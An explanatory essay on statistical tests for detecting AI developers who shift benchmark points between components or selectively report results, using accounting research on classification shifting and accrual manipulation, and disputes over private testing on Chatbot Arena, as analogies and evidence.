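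When a table mixes weak and strong models, a rough estimate of each model's overall ability explains most of the variation in scores, so explaining 94.5% of the variance is less impressive than it sounds. Among a few leading models with similar totals, an error of 4 points could be as large as the real differences between them.

Predictions were much worse for a smaller table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with only a third of its scores filled in. The estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks would explain about 76% of the variance in the others, but the actual predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average score. Saha and colleagues did better on this table with MatrixFormer, but its error was still 0.907 standard deviations with up to 15 scores known.

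These results seem to conflict with the median error of 4.6 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found on a later, larger version of the same collection. One reason is that a few very large errors barely affect a median but can dominate a calculation based on squared errors. Those errors matter here because a test that flags large residuals will also flag them.

### Comparing two residuals

Suppose a tester suspects, before looking at the scores, that a developer moved points from A to B. Let r_A and r_B be the residuals. The test uses the contrast

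C = r_B − r_A.

Subtracting one residual from the other removes any error that affects both predictions equally. If a model is better overall than the tester assumed, both residuals rise by the same amount and their difference stays the same.

If the components have equal weights, moving d points from A to B adds 2d to the contrast, so a shift of 3 points adds 6. Assume that the predictions miss the model's true ability on each subject with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 200 questions per component and scores near 80%, sampling adds a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. If all these errors are independent, the standard deviation of the contrast is

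√(2 × (4² + 2.8²)) ≈ 6.9 points.

A one-sided test at the 5% level flags contrasts above 1.645 × 6.9, or about 11.4 points. In a report with a 3-point shift, the contrast averages 6 points and exceeds 11.4 only about 22% of the time.

The result depends on whether the 4-point error includes sampling noise. Published errors usually do, because researchers compare predictions with measured scores. If the 4 points included it, the standard deviation of the contrast would be 5.7 and the power 28%. With the 6.8-point error implied by Zeng and Papailiopoulos's median, the power would be about 15%. Even with perfect predictions, sampling noise would limit the power to 44% with 200 questions per component.

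When the test has 22% power, most of the reports it flags could be honest. Imagine 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a 3-point shift between the suspected components. The test would flag about 22 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 honest reports, so about two-thirds of the flagged reports would be honest. A large contrast is a reason to ask the developer questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone shifted scores.

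Unequal weights require a different comparison. In the earlier example, where taking one point from English offsets adding 25 points to a minority language, the English residual would add noise and almost no evidence. It would be better to compare the minority language's residual with the average residual of all the other languages, because the average is less noisy and the comparison still removes errors common to every prediction.

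### When the tester doesn't know the pair

Ten components give 90 possible source-destination pairs. The largest contrast among them is the highest residual minus the lowest. With the errors assumed above, this averages about 15 points in an honest report, well over the 11.4 points that would be suspicious for a pair named in advance. With 57 components of the same size, it would average more than 22 points.

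To keep the size at 5% while searching ten components, the tester has to raise the threshold to about 22 points. The table gives the chance that the pair with the shift crosses the threshold:

| Points moved from A to B | Pair named in advance | Pair found by searching ten components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 42% | 4% |
| 8 | 75% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 39% |
| 14 | 99% | 81% |

The tester could instead add up the squares of all ten residuals and flag reports with an unusually high sum. This avoids choosing a pair, but it would detect a 3-point shift only about 7% of the time.

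### Pooling many reports

A tester with many reports can choose each pair by a rule fixed in advance. One rule might compare each developer's flagship benchmark with the benchmark it mentions least in its announcement. Averaging the contrasts reduces the noise. If every developer moved 3 points in the suspected direction, the results would be:

| Reports | Standard deviation of the average contrast | Power |
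| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.9 points | 22% |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 53% |
| 9 | 2.3 points | 83% |
| 25 | 1.4 points | More than 99% |

Pooling reports requires their prediction errors to be independent, which is doubtful if all the reports come from one developer. A developer whose models are good at coding will probably do well at it again with its next model, and a predictor that doesn't account for this will make the same error every time. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the contrast is common to all of a developer's reports. A tester who ignores this and pools 25 honest reports would wrongly detect shifting about 27% of the time, instead of 5%. A tester who allows for it would have only about 50% power with 25 reports, and more reports could not raise the power above about 53%.

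Pooling across developers reduces this problem, but as with the pooled company accounts, the result can't single out any one of them.

### Expenses moved between lines of the accounts

Accounting researchers have applied a pooled test of this kind to tens of thousands of company accounts. The accounts separate core expenses, such as the cost of goods and administration, from special items, unusual or infrequent costs such as closing a factory. Analysts tend to leave out special items when they judge a company's performance. A manager who records an ordinary expense as a special item makes core earnings look better without changing net income. For example, US regulators found that Borden had included $192 million of marketing expenses in a restructuring charge.

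McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, looked for this practice in 76,901 annual results. The test began by predicting each company's core earnings, as a share of sales, from other companies in the same industry and year. The predictors were:

- the previous year's core earnings
- sales relative to operating assets
- sales growth, with a separate effect for falling sales
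- accruals (net income minus cash from operations) for the current and previous years.

The median regression explained 78% of the variation in core earnings.

McVay then tested whether the residuals were higher at companies with larger special items. For each extra dollar of special items, core earnings were 2.2 cents higher than predicted. This estimate is 4.6 times its standard error and implies that companies moved an average of $287,000 a year into special items. But special items explained only 0.03% of the variation in the residuals, so the relation is too weak to identify individual companies.

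A company that closes a loss-making factory may also have higher core earnings because it has really become more efficient. McVay reasoned that such an improvement should last, while expenses moved into a special item should reappear the next year. At companies with no new special item the next year, core earnings fell relative to predictions by 2.6 cents per dollar of the earlier special items. Core earnings did not fall significantly at companies that had another special item, which gave them another chance to move expenses.

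More persuasive evidence came from 190 annual reports with large special items, which McVay classified by hand. Where a special item could have hidden ordinary expenses, core earnings were 27 cents higher than predicted for each dollar of special items. Write-offs of factories and goodwill and losses on asset sales offer little room to hide ordinary expenses, so they serve as a placebo sample. For these items, the difference was 2 cents and could easily be due to chance.

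### The problem with accruals

Part of McVay's result may be mechanical, because accruals include many of the special items. Suppose a company writes down a factory by 10% of its sales. Net income falls but cash doesn't, so accruals fall by 10% of sales. In McVay's median regression, each additional point of accruals raised predicted core earnings by 0.18 points, so the prediction falls by 1.8 points. If actual core earnings stay the same, the residual rises by 1.8 points even though the company hasn't moved any expenses.

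McVay acknowledged this and repeated the analysis without accruals. The estimate went from 2.2 cents above the prediction to 17.4 cents below it, and the fall in the following year became a rise. McVay argues that companies with special items tend to be doing badly, and that a model without accruals predicts too high a figure for them. That is plausible, but the main result still depends on a control variable that could have created it.

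The evidence from the 190 hand-classified reports is stronger. With accruals left out of the model, the estimate for items that could hide expenses was still positive, at 9 cents, though only 1.4 times its standard error, and a clear fall followed the next year. Write-offs also reduce accruals without affecting cash, so a purely mechanical effect should have produced a large estimate for them, but their estimate in the original model was close to zero.

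Later researchers have disagreed about what the pattern means. Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, built an improved model, found strong evidence of shifting and rejected the idea that accruals cause the bias. Nagar and Sen (2016), in *Classification Shifting*, still found shifting after allowing for the possibility that struggling companies temporarily cut spending, which would also raise core earnings for a year. But Stecher and Penno (2019), in *A Theory of Classification*, showed that the same patterns can arise without misreporting, when managers use the categories to tell investors which costs are likely to recur.

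A tester can create a similar mechanical effect by using one suspected component to predict the other. Suppose each point on A adds half a point to the prediction for B, and a model really is 6 points weaker on A than expected. The prediction for B then drops by 3 points. If the model does as well on B as the tester would otherwise have expected, B's residual is +3 and the contrast between the two residuals is 9 points instead of 6. The tester should leave both components out of the predictors and, where possible, use scores that outsiders measured.

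A tester could also adapt McVay's other checks. One is to compare components that outsiders had already measured, where a shift would be easy to catch, with components that only the developer could measure. Larger contrasts among the developer-only components would be more suspicious. Another is to look at the developer's next model, where an apparent strength in coding should disappear if it came from a one-off shift. This check fails if the developer shifts scores the same way every time.

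### Innocent causes of unusual scores

Some models really are specialists. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above GPT-5.5, a much stronger model overall. A predictor that includes this factor can allow for specialisation. But if the tester estimates a model's score on the factor from the developer's own report, points moved from maths to coding will look like specialisation in coding, and the residuals will understate the shift.

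Developers can also train a model for a particular kind of task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research linking their second factor to such training. The resulting scores may overstate how well the model handles other tasks in the same field, even though the developer has reported them correctly.

Models that differ from earlier ones are harder to predict, whatever the difference is. When Smola left out whole families of related models and then predicted their scores, the predictions were usually less accurate. A developer with an original design could therefore attract more suspicion than one whose model is much like its rivals'.

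Differences in test setup can change scores by as much as the shifts a tester hopes to find. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the evaluation software can alter a score by more than 5 points, and that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points. If a developer used different software for B alone, the contrast could change by 5 points, almost as much as a 3-point shift would change it. *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 15 open-weight models that answered the MMLU questions under 100 prompt templates, and treats each model's result on a subject as a distribution across prompts. A tester with similar data could check whether a suspicious score lies within the range that ordinary prompts produce.

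Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, is especially hard to distinguish from shifting. Suppose it raises one of ten equally weighted components by 10 points. The verified total rises by 1 point, and a tester who adjusts the predictions to match the total will raise each of them by 1. The contaminated component has a residual of +9, and the other nine have residuals of −1. A developer who took 1 point from each of nine components and added 9 to the tenth would produce the same residuals. An outsider could tell the difference by re-running the tenth component, because only the contaminated model would get the high score again.

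## How managed reference histories weaken the tests

A tester needs a reference history to call a score unusual: earlier results that show what honest component scores look like. The residual test bases its predictions on published scores, most of which came from AI developers. If some of those developers were already shifting points, the tester has a managed history, and the predictions include part of the shift the test is meant to detect.

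### A constant shift cancels out

Suppose a developer moves δ points from subject A to subject B in its current report. With equal weights, this adds 2δ to the contrast, which is B's residual minus A's. If the reports in the history contain an average shift of δₕ in the same direction, the prediction for B is δₕ too high and the prediction for A is δₕ too low. The contrast then rises by only

2δ − 2δₕ = 2(δ − δₕ).

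In the earlier example, the contrast had a standard deviation of 6.9 points and the tester flagged anything above 11.4. With an honest history, a 3-point shift in the new report adds 6 points to the contrast, and the test catches it 22% of the time. If past reports contain 2-point shifts, the same 3-point shift adds 2 points, and the test catches it 9% of the time. If past reports contain 3-point shifts, it adds nothing, and the test flags the report 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest report compared with an honest history.

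Pooling reports helps in some of these cases. The table gives the power to detect a 3-point shift, assuming independent errors:

| Reports | Honest history | Past shifts of 2 points | Past shifts of 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| 9 | 83% | 22% | 5% |
| 25 | More than 99% | 42% | 5% |
| 100 | More than 99% | 89% | 5% |

Low power in the second column comes from noise, which a tester can reduce by collecting more reports. The average contrast in the last column is zero, so collecting more reports only makes the tester more confident in a wrong answer.

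This can also happen when the history comes from other developers. If the whole industry moves points towards coding, δₕ is the industry's average shift, and the tester can detect only the developers that shift more than average.

### Occasional shifts also raise the threshold

A developer may shift scores in only some of its reports. Let q be the share of past reports that contain a shift of δ. The average contrast in the history is 2δq, so a new shifted report stands out by 2δ(1 − q). The past contrasts also vary more than they should, because some contain 2δ and the others don't. This adds

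4δ²q(1 − q)

to their variance. A tester who estimates the noise from the history will mistake this extra variation for ordinary prediction error and set the threshold too high. For a long history, the power is:

| Share of past reports with the shift | Shift of 3 points | Shift of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 89% |
| 20% | 15% | 42% |
| 50% | 9% | 7% |
| 80% | 6% | 3% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

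The extra variance matters little when the shift is 3 points but a great deal when it is 10. If half of past reports contain the 10-point shift, the threshold rises from 11.4 points to 20, and the test catches only 7% of new shifts. A tester who knew the true noise level would catch 42%.

### Slow drift, and developers who stop

Some developers might begin with an honest report and then move half a point more from A to B with each release, so that the shift reaches 5 points by the eleventh report. A tester who compares each report with the previous one has to detect a 1-point change in the contrast. Both reports are noisy, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and the test flags the change about 6% of the time.

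Comparing the eleventh report with the first raises the power to 27%. But a developer's models may really have improved more at B than at A over ten releases, and a tester making this comparison would mistake that improvement for a shift. Fitting a trend line to allow for such improvement will also remove the effect of the manipulation.

A developer who stops shifting may be flagged for an honest report. If the history contains 3-point shifts, an honest new report lowers the contrast by 6 points. A tester looking for points moved from B to A would flag this report 22% of the time, and 89% of the time if the past shifts were 10 points. The tester can see that something changed, but not which reports were honest. Timing may offer a clue, for example if the change came just as outsiders began to measure A and B. Still, the risk of being flagged gives a developer who expects the test a reason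 to keep shifting.

### Tests of company accruals

Accounting researchers have long used past accounts to judge whether managers have manipulated a company's accruals. *Detecting Earnings Management* (Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, 1995) compared five ways of predicting normal accruals. The tests gave roughly the right number of false alarms for randomly chosen companies, but too many for companies with extreme performance. They also had low power to detect manipulation of plausible size, around 1% to 5% of a company's assets.

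Ian Gow repeated part of this work in *Earnings management*, a textbook chapter with its own code. The replication took 1,000 companies, chose one year at random from each, and used at least ten other years as the history. The last two columns show how often one-sided tests at the 5% level flagged the chosen year:

| Method | Source of the prediction | Accruals too low | Accruals too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
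| Healy | The company's average accruals in other years | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| DeAngelo | Its accruals in the previous year | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Industry | The median for its industry | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Jones | Its sales growth and fixed assets | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Modified Jones | The same, treating growth in unpaid customer bills as suspect | 9.0% | 8.2% |

The Healy method can't detect manipulation that adds the same net amount to accruals every year, and the DeAngelo method misses any manipulation repeated from last year. The industry method misses manipulation that rises and falls with that of other companies. The modified Jones method makes the strongest assumption. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* (Kothari, Leone and Wasley, 2002) points out that it assumes managers left sales alone throughout the history and then produced the entire change in customers' unpaid bills in the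 test year.

The two Jones methods probably give too many false alarms because they fit several parameters to a short history. The predictions then match the fitted years more closely than they would match a new year, so the expected error looks too small. *Earnings management* describes how to correct this by fitting one regression to all the years, with an extra term for the test year, and using that term's standard error. An AI tester should likewise judge a new report by the errors a predictor makes on models it wasn't fitted to.

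A false-alarm rate near 5% doesn't show that the companies were honest. If a manager manipulated the accounts in much the same way every year, a randomly chosen year would look normal too.

Gow then added manipulation of known size to the test year, in steps of 10% of assets. Power was generally well under 50% for amounts below 10%. Real manipulation can be much smaller. US regulators found that the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb overstated its 1993 net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%, partly by pushing contact lenses onto distributors just before year-end. Its assets were about $2.5 billion a year later, so the overstatement was roughly 0.7% of assets.

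These results show ordinary low power rather than the effect of a managed history, because manipulation was added only to the test year and the other years were left as the companies had reported them. If some of those years already contained manipulation, the experiment measured how well the tests detect manipulation beyond the usual amount. Adding manipulation to the other years as well would have made the test year's manipulation harder to detect.

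Tests can also raise false alarms about companies with extreme performance, even if everyone reports honestly. Kothari and colleagues drew 250 samples of 100 companies from particular groups and tested at the 5% level for unusually low accruals, without adding any manipulation. The two Jones methods detected unusually low accruals in 34% to 44% of samples of small companies, 62% to 68% of samples with low operating cash flow, and 85% to 88% of samples with low earnings relative to their share price. Companies in these groups may have been managing their earnings, but accruals also change for ordinary reasons when a company has an unusually bad year. An AI tester who investigates only models with startling results could raise false alarms in the same way, because a history of ordinary models is a poor guide to them.

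Researchers still disagree about how much manipulation such tests have found. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) describes one critic's objection that the implied amounts are implausibly large, and that auditors with much better information apparently fail to notice them. The paper's own method relies on accrual manipulation having to reverse. A company that hides $10 of bad debts this year must report $10 less profit next year, when the customers still haven't paid.

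Even this method needs an assumption about the previous year. If the manager had also hidden $10 then, the reversal of that adjustment would cancel the new one. Gerakos and colleagues assume for simplicity that managers did not adjust the previous year's earnings, though they reached similar conclusions with some versions of a model that allows repeated adjustments. With AI component scores, there is no reversal to check for, because moving points from A to B for one model doesn't force an opposite shift for the next. A developer can therefore repeat the same shift indefinitely.

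### Using each company's own average

Harbaugh and colleagues ran a version of their spread comparison that takes its benchmark from each company's own history. They calculated each segment's average share of costs over the whole period in which the company reported the same segments, and used those shares to predict profits in every year, instead of dividing costs in proportion to sales. For example, if three segments had borne 50%, 20% and 30% of costs on average, they divided each year's costs in those proportions.

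The abnormal spread was 0.086 lower in good years than in bad ones, with a standard error of 0.015. Comparing each company only with itself reduces the difference to 0.073 (standard error 0.021). Both estimates are somewhat smaller than the 0.111 in the main regression.

If managers were shifting costs, they also distorted these averages. The effect can still show up because the theory predicts shifts in opposite directions in good and bad years. For example, a company might have two segments of equal size, a strong one with sales of $110 million and a weak one with $90 million. Total costs are $160 million in a good year and $180 million in a bad one, and an honest split assigns half to each segment. The true gap between the segments' profits is therefore $20 million every year.

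In good years the manager charges 52% of costs to the strong segment, which narrows the reported gap to $13.6 million. In bad years the manager charges it 48%, which widens the gap to $27.2 million. The table shows what a tester would find, along with a company that charges 52% to the strong segment every year:

| Pattern | Strong segment's average share | Abnormal log spread, good years | Abnormal log spread, bad years | Difference |
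| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite shifts, equal numbers of good and bad years | 50% | −0.386 | 0.307 | −0.693 |
| Opposite shifts, four good years for each bad one | 51.2% | −0.172 | 0.551 | −0.723 |
| The same shift every year | 52% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of good and bad years, the shifts cancel and the average share is correct. If good years outnumber bad ones, the average is wrong, so good years look less abnormal than they are and bad years look more abnormal, but the difference between them hardly changes. The tests cannot detect a manager who favours the weak segment every year.

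The average also includes the year under test. If a manager shifts costs in only one of five years, a fifth of the shift enters the average. That year shows only four-fifths of the shift, and each of the others shows a fifth of it in the opposite direction. Comparing that year with the others recovers the full shift, but looking at that year alone would understate it. Because the average also uses later years, nobody could have run this test when the accounts first appeared. The test would also give a wrong result if a segment's true share of costs changed over time and the good years came mostly at one end of the period.

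An AI tester could do something similar by subtracting a developer's average residual on each subject, then comparing the developer's good reports with its bad ones. This would remove a lasting strength in coding along with any constant shift. But a developer that has published only good reports would contribute nothing to the comparison.

### Histories of AI scores

The score matrix compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos shows how developers' own figures can dominate a history. When sources disagreed about a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the release blog if there was one, then the system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks), the technical report, the model's page on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models) and, last, independent leaderboards. They also typically used the test settings that the developer emphasised.

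These rules are reasonable for roughly predicting a model's published score, but detecting shifts calls for the reverse order. Where an outsider's result contradicts the developer's, the matrix keeps the developer's figure, which is the one a tester would most want to check.

About half of the scores came from a source other than the model's own developer, but they aren't necessarily independent. Some came from rivals' announcements, where developers often copy comparison scores from other reports. A shifted score can therefore enter the history a second time under a rival's name. Only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any evaluation by a third party.

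A change in how a developer tests its models can look like a change in how it shifts points between subjects. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their scores mix different prompts, amounts of reasoning, grading models and benchmark versions. If a developer adopted a prompt that helps with subject B halfway through the history, a tester might conclude that the developer had started moving points to B. If the developer later dropped the prompt, the shifting would appear to have stopped.

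Many models are also missing. The raw collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but had scores for only 7.6% of the possible pairs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores. Models that their developers never announced are unlikely to appear. If the missing results were mostly poor, the remaining results make a flattering score look normal.

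### Replacing developers' scores with outsiders'

If every score in the history comes from an outsider, δₕ is zero whatever the developers did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recorded the source of each score they kept, so a tester could replace the developers' scores with outsiders' scores where those exist and drop the rest. The table would then be smaller and its predictions probably less accurate.

Some benchmarks already have enough outside results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For 383 of the models, all the results came from third parties. But only 104 of the results, about 2%, included the minimum information needed to reproduce them. For six model entries, scores from different sources differed by more than the project's threshold for comparability.

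A single outside measurement may also be noisy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one setup on the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grading, because a language model wrote new criteria for each task every time.

If A and B were both this noisy, and the developer and an outsider each ran them once, the difference between the two contrasts would have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and the tester would detect a 3-point shift 14% of the time. That is worse than the 22% with an honest history but better than the 9% with a history that contains 2-point shifts. If the outsider averaged nine runs, the power would rise to 18%. If the developer did too, it would rise to 51%.

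### Leaving out the developer under test

A cheaper precaution is to predict a developer's scores only from other developers' models. If the developer supplied a share w of the history, then

δₕ = w × (the developer's past shift) + (1 − w) × (its rivals' average past shift).

If a developer supplied 30% of the history and always shifts its scores by 3 points, while its rivals report honestly, δₕ is 0.9. Excluding that developer's scores from the history raises the test's power from 15% to 22%. The tester also has to remove any of those scores that reappear in rivals' tables. If the rivals shift their scores by 3 points too, excluding the developer doesn't change the power.

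Leaving out the developer's earlier models as a precaution also makes the tester more likely to mistake the developer's real strength in coding for manipulation, because those models may be the best evidence of that strength.

### Matched controls

To deal with extreme performance, Kothari and colleagues matched each company with the one in the same industry and year that had the closest return on assets, then subtracted the second company's unexplained accruals from the first's. This brought false-alarm rates much closer to 5%. It also raised the standard deviation by 40% to 50%, roughly as expected when the two figures are independent and equally noisy. With samples of 100 companies, the tests detected manipulation of 2% of assets 30% to 50% of the time, and 4% of assets about 90% of the time.

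Matching doesn't reveal manipulation that both companies share. Kothari and colleagues accept this because researchers usually want to know whether an event, such as selling new shares, increased manipulation. When they applied matching to companies that sold new shares, the estimated manipulation shrank, and they could no longer find a reliable reversal afterwards. Matching may have removed a false signal, or the matched companies may have been managing their earnings too.

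An AI tester who wants to know whether a developer shifted scores at all needs a control that couldn't have been shifted. The placebo sample of Harbaugh and colleagues met that standard, and so do open-weight models that outsiders have scored. If the control's contrast is as noisy as the developer's, the power to detect a 3-point shift in one report falls from 22% to 15%. With 25 independent pairs, the power would be about 92%.

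### Reducing the weight of suspicious reports

Financial researchers have a similar problem with event studies, which measure how a share price reacts to news by comparing it with the share's usual behaviour. Earlier news may have disturbed the period they use as a baseline. *Event studies with a contaminated estimation period* proposes a two-state model that reduces the influence of earlier events. Andreou, Louca and Savva (2016), in *Short‐Horizon Event Study Estimation with a STAR Model and Real Contaminated Events*, account for the probability that such events occurred. In tests on simulated prices and real mergers, their method kept the false-alarm rate at the right level and had more power than the standard tests they compared it with.

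Share prices provide an observation every trading day, while an AI developer may have published only a dozen comparable reports. A simpler method uses the median of past contrasts instead of the mean, and estimates the noise from the typical distance to the median. In the earlier case where 20% of past reports contain a 10-point shift, this would raise the power from 42% to about 64%.

Using the median instead of the mean helps only when shifted reports are rare and easy to distinguish from honest ones. When 20% of past reports contain a 3-point shift, the median contrast is 1.1 points too high, barely better than the mean's 1.2. If 80% contain a 10-point shift, the median mostly reflects the shifted reports, and a test for points moved in the opposite direction would flag about 64% of honest reports.

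### How much past shifting would change the result

Without a clean history, a tester can still calculate how much past shifting would reverse the result. For example, a contrast of 4 points is below the threshold of 11.4, but the report would have failed the test against an honest history if past reports were shifted by at least 3.7 points in the same direction, since (11.4 − 4)/2 = 3.7. A contrast of 16 points exceeds the threshold, but past shifts of 2.3 points in the opposite direction would account for the excess.

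The tester can then ask whether shifts of that size are plausible, for example by comparing developers' results for older models with those from third parties, though there may be few models to compare. For MMLU-Pro, *Evaluation Cards* lists only 12 models with results from both the developer and a third party.

Results pooled from many reports are especially sensitive to small past shifts. With 100 reports, the average contrast has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so an average of 2 points would arise by chance in only about two in a thousand honest samples. But past shifts of just 0.5 points in the opposite direction would bring that average below the threshold.

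## Omitted results and samples chosen by the reporter

A developer can report only correct scores and still mislead readers by leaving out benchmarks, model versions or people. Tests that look for wrong scores are much less useful for detecting this kind of selection than for detecting points shifted between results.

### Which benchmarks developers announce

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Only a few were widely used, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the maths competition AIME 2025. Of the 139 announcements, 27 mentioned no benchmark.

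This makes models hard to compare. If rival developers report different coding tests, readers can't tell from the scores which model codes better. Even when developers report the same benchmark, Baack and colleagues found that they may describe it as measuring different abilities. Readers also have no fixed list to check a report against, so they can't tell when a result is missing.

The figures don't show that developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and a score missing from one may appear in the model card, a longer technical document. Their sample also includes models that produce text, images, audio and video, and these different types of model need different benchmarks. Developers also have good reason to drop a test once most models score near 100% on it.

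Of the 139 releases, 104 were open-weight or fully open-source, so outsiders with enough computing power could run the missing benchmarks on them and compare the results with the reported scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made this kind of comparison using existing scores. A sensible place to start would be a benchmark that a developer reported for several models and then dropped while its rivals kept using it.

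### The best of several scores

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, which is a real result but tends to be higher than that version's true score. Suppose every version has a true score of 80, but a test gives 78 or 82 with equal probability. With one version, the average published score is 80. With two, the better score is 82 unless both get 78, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 81. With three, the average is 81.5, and with ten, the published score is almost always 82.

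Real benchmark noise is closer to a normal distribution. For versions that all have a true score of 80% and independent errors, the best score would average:

| Versions tested | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| 27 | 85.7% | 82.5% |

Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which reduces this inflation. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model, using the average of two benchmarks. It was 0.46 when they treated the questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they treated the subjects in one of the benchmarks as the random sample. With 27 versions and 200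 questions, these correlations would reduce the inflation from 5.7 points to 4.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

The lower correlation came mostly from the smaller benchmark, GSM8K. It has 1,319 maths questions and MMLU has 14,042, but each counted for half of the average. GSM8K's score was much noisier, so it contributed about 91% of the variance of the average. A developer who picks the version with the best average is therefore choosing largely by luck on GSM8K.

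Some versions really are better than others, so the highest score is only partly luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the noise in a score on 200 questions. The top-scoring version would then beat the average by about 8 points, and half of that lead would be luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the Elo scale that such ratings usually follow, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

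In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million comparisons and tracked anonymous models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten private models from Google. Developers could test several versions and reveal only the one they chose to release. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and inferred that only some developers knew private testing was available.

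The researchers also tested how much a second attempt could help. They submitted the same small model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

Chance alone could explain the 17-point gap between the identical models. Their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each rating, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A developer can still benefit from this ordinary noise by publishing only the highest rating, which adds about 6 points on average when choosing from two ratings and about 22 when choosing from 27.

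The paper's simulations are less helpful. One passage reports that testing ten versions raises the best rating by about 100 points, and another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Testing 50 equally good versions would produce a gain of about that size if each rating had a standard error of about 5 points, so the disagreement depends largely on how many votes each version receives.

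LMArena also argued that any developer could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the luck in a score disappears as new users vote. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this reply did not address the paper's point. A developer that releases its top-scoring version follows the rule and still gets an inflated rating.

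New votes remove the luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the error to about 5.5 points. By then the developer may already have announced its leaderboard position.

New votes wouldn't remove the benefit of tailoring a model to the site's users. In April 2025 LMArena acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Private tests can help developers tailor a model because they provide more of the users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from the site, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry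 over to the site.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and strictly limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows several private versions, and Arena shares their results only with the developer.

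### How large a lead has to be

The winning score on a leaderboard can be inflated even if every entrant submits one model and hides nothing, because the top model tends to be lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the smaller sets.

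The two leaders had tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation at 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's top score in 2025. Their method placed 13 models in the leading group.

The correction was checked by choosing winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. But the method needs the results of every model in the contest, so it can't correct for versions that a developer tested in private.

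Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stops counting as evidence that the developer has a better model than its rival. The simplest calculation multiplies the number of versions by the probability of a lead at least this large between two equally good models. The lead still counts if the result is at most 5%. A lead of 2 standard errors has a probability of about 2.3%, so it still counts with up to two versions. The limit is 11 versions for a lead of 2.61 standard errors and 38 for a lead of 3.01.

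This calculation is safe however the versions are related, but it is too strict if they are very similar. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related versions can require the same lead as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The equivalent number depends on the correlation between versions, which outsiders can't measure because they haven't seen the losing ones. Yang and Chen therefore report a range and leave readers to judge which correlations are plausible.

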